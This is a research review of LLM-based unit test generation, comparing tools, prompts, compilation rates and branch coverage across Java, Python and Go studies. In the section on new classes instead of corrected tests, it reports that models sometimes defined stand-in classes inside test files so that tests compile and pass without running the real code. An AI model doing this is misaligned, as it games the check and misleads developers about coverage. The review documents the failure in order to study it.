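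These rates may be somewhat too high. For Rust and Go, the automatic classifier checks for undefined names before other compilation errors, so it may also count a real name as invented when the test doesn't import it.

The extra context helped in Rust and Go but seemed to hurt in PHP. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that the context gave models more opportunities to misuse PHP frameworks. Another explanation is that fewer syntax errors exposed more invented calls, since PHP reports an invented function only when the test runs and a syntax error can hide it. GPT-OSS accounts for most of the rise in hallucinated APIs. In PHP, its syntax and compilation failures fell from 48% to 31% of attempts, while its hallucinated APIs rose from 35% to 54%. For GPT-5.2, hallucinations in PHP fell from 47% to 38%.

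All the projects are public and have at least 500 stars on GitHub, so models may have seen some of their code in training. The rates for private projects could be higher.

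## Whole-project test suites: how many generated tests are lost

Invented calls lower coverage by removing tests, but tests also fail for other reasons. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, a replication study from January 2026, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis generated tests for every class in six open-source Java projects (393 classes and 3,657 methods in total) and counted how many tests were lost. Earlier evaluations had used hand-picked classes, which may not be typical of a full project.

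### A plain prompt and four specialised tools

The researchers wanted to know whether tools designed around older models such as GPT-3.5 still help with newer ones. For comparison, they used a plain prompt containing the source code of a class, the name of one of its methods and an instruction to write all the tests needed to cover that method completely. A script corrects the package name, the imports and the name of the test class, then runs the tests. If anything fails, the script sends the errors back to the model for correction, up to five times.

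The four specialised tools use a similar loop but guide the model more closely:

- HITS has the model split a method into smaller blocks and write tests for each block.
- SymPrompt works out the possible paths through a method and asks for a test of each path.
- TestSpark adds the code of any parent class from which the class inherits.
- CoverUp measures the coverage of the first tests and asks for more tests of the lines they missed.

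These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one method at a time | 49.95% | 35.33% | 33.82% | 11,718 |
| HITS | 42.43% | 29.49% | 27.97% | 23,865 |
| SymPrompt | 40.95% | 27.19% | 28.40% | 8,413 |
| CoverUp | 38.85% | 25.11% | 26.26% | 12,264 |
| Plain prompt, whole class at once | 33.53% | 21.05% | 22.08% | 1,510 |
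| TestSpark | 23.65% | 16.48% | 13.88% | 7,963 |

The plain prompt's lead in branch coverage comes from a single project. HITS covered more branches in five of the six projects, but in Event-ruler, an Amazon Web Services project, it covered 5.00% while the plain prompt covered 32.10%. The totals in the table weight every branch equally, so projects with more branches count for more. If each project counts equally, HITS averages 42.9% and the plain prompt 38.3%.

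The plain prompt also had the highest total branch coverage with two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. All four tools were versions built into ChatUniTest, a test-generation plugin, and the originals might perform differently. The results suggest that the extra techniques bring little overall benefit, but they are weaker evidence that a plain prompt is better.

### From generated tests to usable tests

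No approach came close to full coverage. One reason is that many of the tests were unusable, even after the repair rounds. Working one method at a time, GPT-4o-mini produced 12,158 tests with the plain prompt:

| Outcome | Tests | Share of all generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 1,904 | 15.7% |
| Compiles but does not pass | 3,762 | 30.9% |
| Passes | 6,492 | 53.4% |

Averaged over the three models, 82.17% of tests compiled with prompts for a single method and 78.89% with prompts for a whole class. The paper's text reports passing rates of 59.42% for single methods and 55.98% for whole classes, but the three method-level rates in its table average 58.76%.

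Two-thirds of the tests that GPT-4o-mini lost compiled but failed at run time. With method-by-method prompts, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 lost about as many tests to compilation errors as to run-time failures. With whole-class prompts, Llama 3.3 lost 1,387 tests to compilation errors and 403 to run-time failures.

The coverage figures count only tests that pass, so a test that reaches a difficult branch and then states the wrong result adds nothing.

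A higher compilation rate did not always mean higher coverage. DeepSeek's method-level tests compiled slightly less often than GPT-4o-mini's (83.02% against 84.34%) but covered more branches (49.95% against about 35%). DeepSeek wrote more tests, and a larger share of them passed. It may also have seen all six projects in training, because its training data runs to December 2024.

Lost tests also differ in how much they reduce coverage. Konstantinou and colleagues merged GPT-4o-mini's passing tests from the whole-class and method-level prompts, and the resulting 8,125 tests covered 38.74% of branches. They then tried a method that starts with whole-class prompts and goes on to single methods only where some branches remain uncovered. It reached 38.84% with 4,326 passing tests and about 20% fewer requests to the model.

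Almost half the tests in the merged set were therefore unnecessary for branch coverage. In the parcel example, coverage would not change if one of ten tests with a light parcel were lost, but a branch would go uncovered without the only test with a heavy parcel. Researchers would have to repair the discarded tests and measure coverage again to learn how much coverage was lost.

### New classes instead of corrected tests

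The models sometimes reacted to error messages in an unexpected way. Instead of correcting the test, they added a new class or interface meant to replace part of the project's existing code. Suppose the compiler rejects `p.addParcel(1500)` and the model responds with this file:

```java
class PostageTest {
    static class Postage {
        int addParcel(int grams) { return 5; }
    }

    @Test
    void heavyParcel() {
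        Postage p = new Postage();
        int price = p.addParcel(1500);
        assertEquals(5, price);
    }
}
```

The test now compiles and passes, because Java uses the `Postage` class inside the test file instead of the real one. It runs none of the project's code, so coverage of the real `add` method is zero. A repair loop that checks only for errors would accept this file.

Extra classes or interfaces appeared in 3.89% of the files generated with CoverUp, 3.98% with the plain prompt, 5.14% with SymPrompt, 6.01% with HITS and 6.24% with TestSpark. About 10% to 30% of the added classes were empty. DeepSeek, for example, generated a class named `TestClass` that contained only a comment. An empty class can fix a compile error caused by a missing name, but it contains no code to test.

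These percentages overstate how often the models avoided an error, because Konstantinou and colleagues left helper classes out of their evaluation. Some code can't be tested without a helper class, and the models' attempts to write them mostly failed.

### Five prompting styles without repair

Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation*, asked four models for tests of whole Java classes, using five styles of prompt and 30 attempts per class with each style. They measured the output without using a repair loop, adding missing imports or correcting anything else.

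The classes came from three collections: Defects4J, which contains real bugs from open-source projects; SF110, a varied set of Java programs; and a set of 31 classes written after May 2023. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote tests for all 690 classes. GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B wrote tests for only the 31 newest classes because of the cost.

| Stage | Files | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 216,300 | 100% |
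| Contain test code | 190,619 | 88.1% |
| Have valid Java syntax | 171,187 | 79.1% |
| Compile | 20,530 | 9.5% |

Only 12% of the files with valid syntax compiled. This is much lower than the rates of about 80% in the replication study, partly because one wrong line here loses a whole file. Konstantinou and colleagues instead removed individual tests that did not compile and kept the rest where they could. They also used newer models, corrected the imports and allowed five rounds of repair.

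Prompt style made a considerable difference. The following rates, calculated from the published counts, show what share of GPT-3.5's syntactically valid files compiled.

| Style | What the prompt asks the model to do | Defects4J | SF110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Write the tests | 13.7% | 27.9% |
| Few-shot | Write the tests after seeing an example class with its tests | 13.5% | 24.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | List the methods, write basic tests, then add edge cases | 18.4% | 30.2% |
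| Tree-of-thoughts | Imagine three experts who propose and compare tests | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Guided tree-of-thoughts | Imagine three experts who follow the chain-of-thought steps | 27.5% | 40.9% |

The guided style doubled the zero-shot rate on Defects4J, but nearly three-quarters of the files still failed. More elaborate instructions do not supply the names of methods in other classes. Ouédraogo and colleagues found that prompts with explicit reasoning steps reduced some errors, such as using private methods, but had little effect on names the compiler could not find.

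The paper's abstract gives compilation failure rates of "up to 86%", but that figure matches a different result, the share of GPT-3.5's compilation errors on the newest code that came from names the compiler could not find. Some failure rates were higher. 89% of GPT-4's files with valid syntax failed to compile, as did more than 99% of Mistral's on the same code.

The newest set is the only one that all four models attempted. Their compilation errors there break down as follows:

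| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot find a name | 86.5% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 67.9% |
| Package does not exist | 7.9% | 16.5% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| Name is private | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong arguments to a method or constructor | 1.9% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Other | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

Ouédraogo and colleagues treat the first row as a sign of hallucination, but it counts errors for real names as well as invented ones. The compiler reports "cannot find symbol" for `p.addParcel(1500)`, and also for `assertEquals` if the file lacks its import. A single missing import can produce an error on every line that uses the name. The first row is therefore an upper limit on invented methods and other names, and the true share may be much lower.

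The private-name errors involve names that exist. If a test reads `p.total`, the compiler reports an error because `total` is a private field of `Postage`. A tool that checked only whether `total` exists would miss the mistake.

Of the test files generated by the search-based tool EvoSuite, 98.1% compiled for Defects4J and all compiled for SF110. EvoSuite knows which methods are available, but 1.9% of its Defects4J files still failed to compile. It also produced no tests for two of the Defects4J projects.

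### How much of the loss comes from invented names

Invented calls normally stop a Java test from compiling, so they cannot directly explain most of the 3,762 GPT-4o-mini tests that compiled and then failed. They could explain some or all of the 1,904 tests that did not compile, but the replication study does not break these down by cause. Some may have been correct tests that shared a file with a bad import.

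*BreakGuard* (2026) used generated tests to detect when a library update breaks a program that depends on it. Its best configuration, based on Qwen3-Coder, had no repair loop, and only 33.5% of its tests compiled. Undefined names caused 62% of the compilation failures examined, and undefined packages caused another 22%. These proportions resemble those reported by Ouédraogo and colleagues, and missing imports may again account for some of the undefined names.

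Shi and colleagues found a different mix of failures in tests that newer models wrote for self-contained Java functions. Of 14,320 test files, 1,437 failed to compile, including 432 because of unresolved names and 446 because they tried to use something private. Another 707 compiled but stopped with an unexpected exception, 623 had a wrong expected result, and 1,073 were empty placeholders from a single tool. Invented names should be less common here than in whole-project testing, because self-contained functions make few calls to other parts of a project.

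Kitsios, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) found in *No More Import Errors* that GPT-5.2 made an import error in 18 of 103 tasks that asked for a Java test to reproduce a known bug. They counted both classes that do not exist and real classes imported from the wrong package. In the tests that Cai and colleagues sorted by hand, missing imports and dependencies were more common than invented names.

Correcting a bad name often exposes another fault. When Kitsios and colleagues forced models to write only valid imports, on average just 14% of the tests that had contained import errors became correct. The rest presumably also had problems in their set-up or assertions. Most studies record only one cause for each lost test, usually the first error that stopped it, so their counts tend to leave out these later faults.

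Error categories can also be too broad to separate the causes. *TAM-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models maintain existing test files, classed more than 60% of most models' invalid outputs as execution errors. The problems it describes include undefined names in Go, and null values and out-of-range positions in Java. A list of valid methods would help with the undefined names but not the other two.

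Many of the remaining losses come from wrong assertions and faulty mocks. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that wrong assertions are the main reason that tests fail after compiling, but they also found badly mocked dependencies when they inspected tests by hand. They could not reliably tell whether a test failed because of a wrong expected result or a faulty set-up.

A faulty mock can lower coverage without causing any failure, even if every method in it is real. Suppose a shop's checkout code has a special branch for cheap delivery, and a test replaces `Postage` with a mock that returns 5 for every parcel. The test runs without ever reaching the cheap-delivery branch. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) describes this type of mistake, in which a model replaces several responses that depend on the input with a single response.

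The exact loss rates are probably out of date. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, the four models in the prompting study are older, and all of them are well behind the models of December 2026. Among the newer models that Shi and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate, with 13.4% of its test files unusable.

That result comes from self-contained functions, and newer models still lost many more tests in real projects. In experiments by Le Quang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 given the whole source file produced a working test in 12–36% of attempts, depending on the programming language, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 15–34%. These results can't be compared directly with the Java studies because the languages and tasks differ, but low compilation and passing rates are not confined to models from 2024.

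Other losses become more prominent with coding agents, which can search a project and run its tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) examined 675 runs of an agent based on GPT-5.6. In the weakest runs, the agent skipped relevant code, wrote trivial assertions or used coverage reports poorly.

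## Hard-to-cover branches: the TELPA experiments

Some branches stay uncovered even after a tool has written many working tests. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied such branches in Python projects in *Enhancing LLM-based Test Generation for Hard-to-Cover Branches via Program Analysis*. They built TELPA, a system that finds the parts of a project relevant to a branch and gives them to a language model. TELPA raised coverage considerably, but the experiments do not show how much of the gain came from fewer invented calls.

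### Branches that need exact set-up

A branch can be hard to reach because the test needs an object that is complicated to build. The TELPA paper takes an example from typesystem, a Python library for describing and checking data. In simplified form, the code is:

```python
def set_definitions(field, definitions):
    ...
    if isinstance(field, Array) and field.items is not None:
        if isinstance(field.items, (list, tuple)):
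            ...    # the hard branch
        else:
            ...
```

In typesystem, a `Field` describes one value and an `Array` describes a list of values. The array's `items` attribute can hold a single `Field` for all the values, or a list or tuple of `Field` objects. The code reaches the hard branch only when `items` is a list or tuple. The existing tools Pynguin and CODAMOSA each ran on this code for 20 minutes without reaching that branch.

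This test would get there:

```python
def test_array_with_two_fields():
    first = Field()
    second = Field()
    array = Array(items=[first, second])
    set_definitions(array, {})
```

The empty dictionary stands in for the project's definitions, which have no effect on this condition. The test has to create the fields, pass them to `Array` under the right parameter name and then call `set_definitions`. Small changes to the line that builds the array have different effects:

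| How the test builds the array | Result |
|---|---|
| `Array()` | The test runs, but `items` is `None`, so it never reaches the inner `if` |
| `Array(items=Field())` | The test runs but takes the `else` side |
| `Array(fields=[Field()])` | The test stops with a `TypeError`, because `fields` is an invented parameter |
| `Array(items=[Field()])` | The test enters the hard branch |

A list of valid parameters would help only with the `TypeError`. The tests that take the wrong branch already run, but they need a different value.

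A condition can also depend on a method defined elsewhere. The paper's example is from apimd, a tool that generates documentation for Python code:

```python
def is_public_family(name):
    for n in name.split('.'):
        if is_magic(n):
            ...    # the hard branch
    ...

def is_magic(name):
    name = name.rsplit('.', maxsplit=1)[-1]
    return name[:2] == name[-2:] == '__'
```

Here one call is enough, for instance `is_public_family("parcel.__init__")`. The difficulty is finding a name with a part that begins and ends with two underscores. Python programmers call such names "magic", so a model might guess the rule, but only the code of `is_magic` confirms it.

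Other branches depend on what happened before the call. *TATG* (Wang, Xu and Briand, 2026) gives the example of a Java class that reads a stream of tokens, such as field names and numbers. Three branches of its `nextTextValue` method run only if the reader is already at a field name and the next token is of a particular kind. A test that creates a new reader and immediately calls the method may reach only the exception at the end.

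### A correct input lost to another line

A test can contain the right input for a deep branch and still add no coverage. *TestART* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. Its `getShortClassName` method turns Java's internal class names into short, readable ones. One branch handles names with an `L` after the opening bracket and a semicolon at the end, such as `[Ljava.lang.String;`, the internal name for an array of strings.

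The search-based tool EvoSuite tried `[L2`. Its test ran and passed, but without the semicolon it could not enter the branch. GPT-3.5 chose the right input in the following test, which is shortened here:

```java
@Test
public void testGetShortClassName() {
    String result1 = ClassUtils.getShortClassName(null);
    assertEquals("", result1);
    String result4 = ClassUtils.getShortClassName("[Ljava.lang.String;");
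    assertEquals("String[]", result4);
}
```

The compiler rejected the first call because `getShortClassName` has one version for text and another for class objects, and a plain `null` could match either. After a repair changed `null` to `(String) null`, the test ran and covered the branch. The model had not invented anything, but until the repair, the error affected coverage the same way an invented method would.

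A long set-up gives a model more chances to make such a mistake. The earlier illustration assumed that each call is right 98% of the time. If we lower that to 95% to allow for less familiar project code, and still assume that mistakes are independent, every call is right in 86% of tests with three calls (0.95³) and 54% of tests with twelve (0.95¹²).

Real mistakes are not independent. If all twelve calls use the same class, a model that has learned the class correctly will probably get every call right, while one that has learned it incorrectly may get several wrong. The whole test can therefore succeed more than 54% of the time. But retrying helps less than it would if mistakes were independent, in which case three attempts at the twelve-call test would all fail only about 10% of the time. Gu and colleagues report that models tend to repeat similar errors, so all three attempts may contain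 the same wrong call.

### Why search-based tools stall

Pynguin does for Python roughly what EvoSuite does for Java. Because it builds its tests from code that exists, it doesn't invent method names.

The difficulty is finding the right combination of calls and values. For a condition such as `grams > 1000`, a search-based tool can measure how close a test came. A value of 900 is closer than 200, so it is a better starting point for the next mutation. The check on `field.items` only passes or fails. In apimd, `is_magic` rejects a name with underscores at one end just as it rejects a name with none, so the search gets no signal that it is getting closer.

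CODAMOSA adds a language model to Pynguin. When coverage stops rising, it prompts the model to write new tests, giving it as much of the module's source code as possible. Pynguin then uses these tests as starting points for further mutation.

*Navigating the Labyrinth* (Liao, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between valid tests and coverage on 2,258 Java methods, each with at least one branching condition and a dependence on variables or methods defined outside it. A test was valid if it compiled and reached the method being tested without an exception. The last four tools in the table use GPT-4o-mini, and JUnitGenie is the researchers' own tool.

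| Tool | Valid tests | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Randoop (random calls) | 95.85% | 8.86% |
| EvoSuite (search-based) | 95.11% | 40.84% |
| ChatTester | 49.59% | 23.70% |
| CoverUp | 49.65% | 30.78% |
| HITS | 56.95% | 32.13% |
| JUnitGenie | 69.88% | 56.86% |

Randoop had the highest share of valid tests but the lowest coverage. EvoSuite beat three of the four model-based tools, so using a language model does not guarantee an advantage on complex code. Raising EvoSuite's time limit for each method from 300 to 600 seconds increased its branch coverage by only 0.69 percentage points.

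JUnitGenie's lead may be partly due to the number of tests it wrote. It wrote 20,305 and EvoSuite wrote 3,398, so it had many more chances to reach each branch.

### How TELPA works

TELPA leaves the easy branches to a search-based tool, because a language model takes much longer to write each test. It then works as follows:

1. Pynguin or CODAMOSA runs until coverage has not risen for two minutes. TELPA takes the methods that still have uncovered branches and starts with those that have the lowest coverage.
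2. A backward analysis finds chains of calls in the same module that end at the target method. One of these might build an `Array` and pass it to `set_definitions`, which would show the model how real code does it. If several chains start from the same method, TELPA keeps the shortest. It also collects the constructors of the classes involved.
3. A forward analysis starts from the conditions in the target method and collects the methods that affect them. For apimd, this adds the code of `is_magic`. If a condition uses a variable, TELPA traces the variable back to the methods that produced its value.
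4. TELPA picks a small set of existing tests that enter the method but miss the branch, and uses them as counter-examples. The first is the test that covers most of the method. TELPA then keeps adding the test that contributes the most new coverage, until no remaining test contributes any.
5. The model summarises what the method does and then writes tests that differ from the counter-examples. TELPA runs them, adds them to the pool and tries again with another chain of calls and fresh counter-examples.

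The counter-examples "failed" only because they missed the branch. Each one runs far enough to cover part of the target method, so it also shows the model some valid calls. TELPA has no repair loop, so it doesn't fix a new test that stops at an invented parameter.

### Results on 27 Python projects

Yang and colleagues ran the experiments on 486 modules from 27 open-source projects, with 20 minutes for each module, and averaged the results of three runs. TELPA used Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2, an open model. CODAMOSA used it too, because OpenAI had shut down Codex, the model CODAMOSA was designed for.

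The researchers also tested a general prompt. Like TELPA, it takes over from the first tool, but it supplies as much of the module's code as possible instead of a selection.

| | Branch coverage | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pynguin when it stalled | 44.77% | 63.23% |
| Pynguin for the full 20 minutes | 48.80% | 66.02% |
| Pynguin, then the general prompt | 53.56% | 68.85% |
| Pynguin, then TELPA | 64.12% | 76.36% |
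| CODAMOSA when it stalled | 44.72% | 59.13% |
| CODAMOSA for the full 20 minutes | 51.93% | 67.83% |
| CODAMOSA, then the general prompt | 50.23% | 62.55% |
| CODAMOSA, then TELPA | 63.48% | 75.51% |

Pynguin ran for an average of 2.57 minutes before the switch, and most of that was the two-minute wait for further progress. Over the remaining 17 minutes, Pynguin raised its branch coverage by only 4 percentage points, while TELPA gained 19. The paper's headline improvement of 31.39% over Pynguin is relative. TELPA reached 64.12% coverage and Pynguin reached 48.80%, a difference of about 15 points.

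The general prompt was a weaker use of the time. After CODAMOSA had stalled, it did slightly worse than letting CODAMOSA continue.

The two projects behind the paper's examples, apimd and typesystem, had quite different results. On apimd, branch coverage was 43.30% with Pynguin alone, 55.76% with the general prompt and 81.31% with TELPA, the largest gain over Pynguin in any of the 27 projects. On typesystem, the general prompt reached 57.21% after Pynguin, ahead of TELPA's 51.11%, but after CODAMOSA it reached only 24.12%, compared with 72.59% for TELPA. Because results on one project can vary this much with the tool that ran first, the averages are safer evidence than the result for any single project.

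To see which parts of TELPA mattered, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time:

| Branch coverage | After Pynguin | After CODAMOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Full TELPA | 64.12% | 63.48% |
| Without backward analysis | 56.32% | 50.79% |
| Without forward analysis | 58.82% | 53.66% |
| Without counter-examples | 55.44% | 50.31% |
| With randomly chosen counter-examples | 58.60% | 51.58% |
| Without adding new tests to the pool | 58.72% | 51.15% |

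Counter-examples mattered most, slightly more than the backward analysis. When TELPA runs after Pynguin, the losses from removing the two analyses and the counter-examples one at a time add up to 21.8 points, about twice TELPA's lead over the general prompt. The losses therefore can't be treated as separate shares of the improvement, and the parts seem to work largely in combination.

Without the first step, TELPA had to write every test itself, and branch coverage fell to 53.45% because the model spent much of its time on easy branches. This version still improved coverage for 259 of the 603 methods that neither Pynguin nor CODAMOSA had covered at all. When run after Pynguin, TELPA reached 60.27% with a much smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion weights, so the method does not depend on one particular model.

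### Valid calls or better values?

Yang and colleagues name hallucination as the main reason that TELPA still misses branches, and mention tests that pass non-existent parameters. They don't report how many such tests TELPA or the general prompt produced. TELPA may have raised coverage by reducing invalid calls, by suggesting better values, or both.

TELPA's parts don't neatly separate the benefit of correct names from other benefits. Backward analysis gives the model a real call to a constructor, which contains both the parameter names and a realistic value. Forward analysis is more likely to help with values, as in apimd, where the model can already identify the method to call. The counter-examples provide the clearest hint. Choosing them by coverage instead of at random added another 5.5 points after Pynguin, even though randomly chosen tests also contain valid calls. That gain is more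 likely to come from better information about what earlier tests had covered than from better information about names.

Later experiments on Java recorded the share of working tests as well as coverage. *LLM Test Generation via Iterative Hybrid Program Analysis* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2025) introduced PANTA, which selects the paths through a method that a model should test next. PANTA first finds a small set of paths that together cover every branch. After each round of tests, it chooses up to two paths per method that still contain uncovered code: the one with the most missed lines and branches, and the one it has tried least often. The prompt lists the statements on each path and marks every condition as true or false.

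One example is `parsePattern` in Commons CLI, a library for reading command-line options. The method reads text one character at a time, and an exclamation mark means that an option is required. Tests by Llama 3.3 70B missed the branch for the exclamation mark and the case where the text defines no option. A path that includes both conditions leads to the input `"!"`, which covers both. The model could already call the method but had not tried that value.

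PANTA's ablation covered 130 complex classes from 14 projects, again with Llama 3.3 70B:

| Information given to the model | Tests that pass | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, one attempt | 52.45% | 24.87% |
| Source code, repeated attempts with repair | 58.40% | 50.64% |
| The same, plus the locations of uncovered code | 55.81% | 50.08% |
| The same, plus selected paths (full PANTA) | 55.92% | 60.83% |

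Coverage rose by 10 points between the second row and the last, while the passing rate fell by 2.5. The researchers suggest that an unguided model avoids complicated paths and writes easier tests, which are more likely to pass. Line numbers alone did not help, so the model needed information on how to reach the code as well as where it was.

This is good evidence that coverage can rise without a higher share of working tests. It is weaker evidence about invented names, because a test can also fail on a wrong assertion.

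JUnitGenie's ablation measures validity more directly, because a wrong assertion does not make a test invalid in that study. JUnitGenie works on one path at a time and supplies only the types, conditions and outside methods relevant to that path. It then allows up to five rounds of repair.

| Information given to GPT-4o-mini | Valid before repair | Valid after repair | Branch coverage after repair |
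|---|---|---|---|
| Focal method | 33.49% | 65.81% | 37.65% |
| Focal method and unfiltered project context | 20.32% | 63.44% | 34.44% |
| One path at a time with selected context | 45.60% | 69.88% | 56.86% |

Selected context made more of the first drafts valid, so it did prevent some bad calls or other errors, but most of that advantage disappeared after repair. In the final results, selected context was ahead of the focal method alone by 4 points in valid tests and 19 points in branch coverage. Valid calls are unlikely to account for most of that coverage gain.

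Unfiltered context made the results worse. For a method called `withZone` in the date library Joda-Time, the context was 9,489 tokens long and included 40 other methods, and the resulting tests covered nothing. TELPA's general prompt may have had the same problem.

The 4-point gain in validity is an average, so it could still have added a good deal of coverage if JUnitGenie prevented invalid calls mainly in tests for hard branches. To isolate the effect of invalid calls, researchers would have to correct only those calls in failed tests, leave the input values unchanged and measure coverage again. The repair of `getShortClassName` amounts to this experiment on a single test, which needed no other change.

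Valid calls may also have mattered more for TELPA than for the two Java systems. Both Java systems include a repair loop, which fixes many invalid tests whatever the prompt contains. TELPA has none, so any reduction in invented parameters would have affected its coverage more directly. Based on the Java results, better values are more likely to be the main cause of TELPA's gain, but valid calls could also have contributed substantially.

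### Path guidance with a newer model

*NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) repeated PANTA's experiment with a newer model and added a step that works out input values before the model writes a test. If a path depends only on numbers, a constraint solver calculates values that satisfy its conditions or shows that none exist. For paths that involve objects, about 81% of all paths, one language model proposes an input and another checks it.

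| | Tests that pass | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PANTA with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65.92% | 65.15% |
| NEUROTESTGEN with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.34% | 70.87% |
| PANTA with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.81% | 87.24% |
| NEUROTESTGEN with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.88% | 88.89% |

With both models, the extra step raised coverage but barely changed the passing rate, which again suggests that the gain came from better values. Coverage rose by 5.7 points with Haiku but only 1.7 with Sonnet, which often found suitable values without the extra step.

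Changing the model made a much larger difference than adding the extra step. Sonnet's tests passed far more often and covered far more branches, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra coverage came from valid calls and how much from better values. The projects are old and public, so Sonnet may also have seen their code or tests in training. TATG records the set-up each branch needs and whether an earlier test has reached it, and its results suggest that better guidance can still help on difficult code. Wang and colleagues report that, with open models from 2026, its branch coverage on 141 complex Java methods was on average 20.14 points higher than that of earlier tools, including PANTA.

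NEUROTESTGEN left branches uncovered for several reasons. Some paths were impossible. In one method, the chosen path skipped a loop but required a counter to be 63, a value it could reach only inside that loop. In another case, the input was right, but the test expected `false` where the method correctly returned `true`. Three rounds of repair did not fix the assertion, so the system discarded the test and the path stayed uncovered.

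Missing definitions also caused problems, especially in programs with many classes of their own. For example, the `decode` method in Commons Codec takes a `Context` object, whose class is defined in a file the prompt did not include. The path required the object's `eof` field to be false at the start, but the model proposed an input with `eof` set to true.

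## Looking up definitions while the test is written: RATester

NEUROTESTGEN got a `Context` object wrong because its prompt did not include the file that defines the class. *Enhancing LLM's Ability to Generate More Repository-Aware Unit Tests* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces RATester, a system for the programming language Go. To prevent calls to non-existent methods and calls with the wrong parameters, RATester fetches missing definitions while the model is writing the test. It gets them from a language server, the program behind an editor's "go to definition" feature.

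### A method that returns nothing

The paper's main example comes from gin, a Go framework for web servers. The focal method, `PATCH`, tells the server which function to run when a certain type of web request arrives. The open model DeepSeek-Coder wrote a test that included this function:

```go
router.PATCH("/patch", func(c *Context) error {
    return c.String(http.StatusOK, "Hello, World")
})
```

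`String` is a real method of gin's `Context` type that sends text back to the user. But it returns nothing, so the `return` line has no value to pass on and the compiler rejects the test. The model may have confused gin with Echo, another Go framework, where such functions return the result of `String`.

The researchers then put the definition of `Context` above the focal method, and the model wrote a version that compiled:

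```go
router.PATCH("/patch", func(c *Context) {
    c.String(200, "PATCH method on /patch")
})
```

In another gin test, the model CodeLlama set the `Data` field to a piece of text, although the field holds a list of values. RATester looked up the definition and wrote a list.

All the names in these two examples are real, but the model used them wrongly because it lacked information that their definitions contain. Invented names are harder to handle because they have no definition to look up.

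### Looking up each new name

RATester works as follows:

1. Before the test begins, it asks gopls, the Go language server, about the types that the focal method belongs to, accepts and returns. It adds their definitions and documentation to the prompt.
2. The model writes the test one token at a time. RATester joins the tokens together for as long as they could form a name.
3. A token that cannot belong to a name, such as a bracket, shows that the name is complete. If the context in the prompt does not yet include that name, RATester asks gopls for the definition and adds it.
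4. The model continues the test with the longer prompt, up to a limit of 512 tokens.

The order in which names appear matters because a lookup can influence only the code written after it. In the gin test, the model writes `Context` before it specifies what the function returns, so the definition of `Context`, which lists its methods, can influence both the word `error` and the `return` on the next line. Looking up only `String` would be too late, because the model would already have written `return`.

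### When the lookup finds nothing

Suppose a Go version of the parcel class has a method called `Add`, but the model writes `p.AddParcel(`. The language server, gopls, has no definition to return. Yin and colleagues write that RATester uses gopls to check whether a new name exists, but their pseudocode has no step for handling a name that doesn't exist. It adds each token to the test as soon as the model produces it and never removes it. If the software follows the pseudocode, `AddParcel` stays in the test and the model goes on to write the call's argument.

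RATester can still prevent the mistake earlier. When the model writes `Postage`, RATester fetches a definition that can list the type's real methods, so the model may see `Add` before it chooses a method. This works only if the model then picks a method from the list.

A test also introduces names of its own, such as `p` and `price`, so the system could not reject every unknown name. It would have to distinguish a new variable from a call to a missing method.

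*Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (Schena, Mustafin and Kotovich, 2026) describes a tool that does reject bad suggestions. It asks a model to write contracts (formal conditions that must hold before or after a piece of code runs) in the programming language Eiffel, and discards any that start from an unknown name or pass the wrong number of arguments. Discarding a contract is easier than discarding a line of a test, because later lines of the test may depend on that line.

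### Results on eight Go projects

Yin and colleagues generated one test for each of 11,195 functions and methods in eight popular projects. They compared RATester with ChatUniTest, which adapts the context in the prompt to the method being tested and then repairs tests that fail. Both tools used DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion weights. The compilation rate in this study is the share of tests that compile and run.

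| Project | Compilation rate, ChatUniTest | Compilation rate, RATester | Line coverage, ChatUniTest | Line coverage, RATester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beego | 56.38% | 68.75% | 27.85% | 31.91% |
| echo | 39.65% | 45.58% | 23.09% | 24.50% |
| fiber | 42.44% | 59.61% | 19.33% | 26.31% |
| frp | 52.35% | 66.90% | 13.20% | 14.43% |
| gin | 63.56% | 69.49% | 53.92% | 58.09% |
| hugo | 48.76% | 61.51% | 18.78% | 25.02% |
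| nps | 53.11% | 64.84% | 12.66% | 16.82% |
| traefik | 46.25% | 58.05% | 11.69% | 12.92% |
| Average | 50.31% | 61.84% | 22.57% | 26.25% |

The average compilation rate was 11.5 percentage points higher with RATester, but line coverage was only 3.7 points higher. The relative increases were closer, at 23% for compilation and 16% for coverage, so the extra tests added somewhat less coverage on average than the others did. The results also varied by project. In frp, the compilation rate rose by 14.6 points and coverage by 1.2, while in gin they rose by 5.9 and 4.2.

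RATester's tests detected 2,021 of 21,054 planted faults, or 9.6%, compared with 1,826 for ChatUniTest. The paper abstract's figure of 25 more faults than the closest competitor is the average per project.

The study does not report branch coverage, so it cannot show whether the lookups helped with hard-to-cover branches. Writing one test per function also makes it difficult to cover every branch. The study also does not count invented calls, and some of the improvement may come from correcting misused real names, as in the two gin examples.

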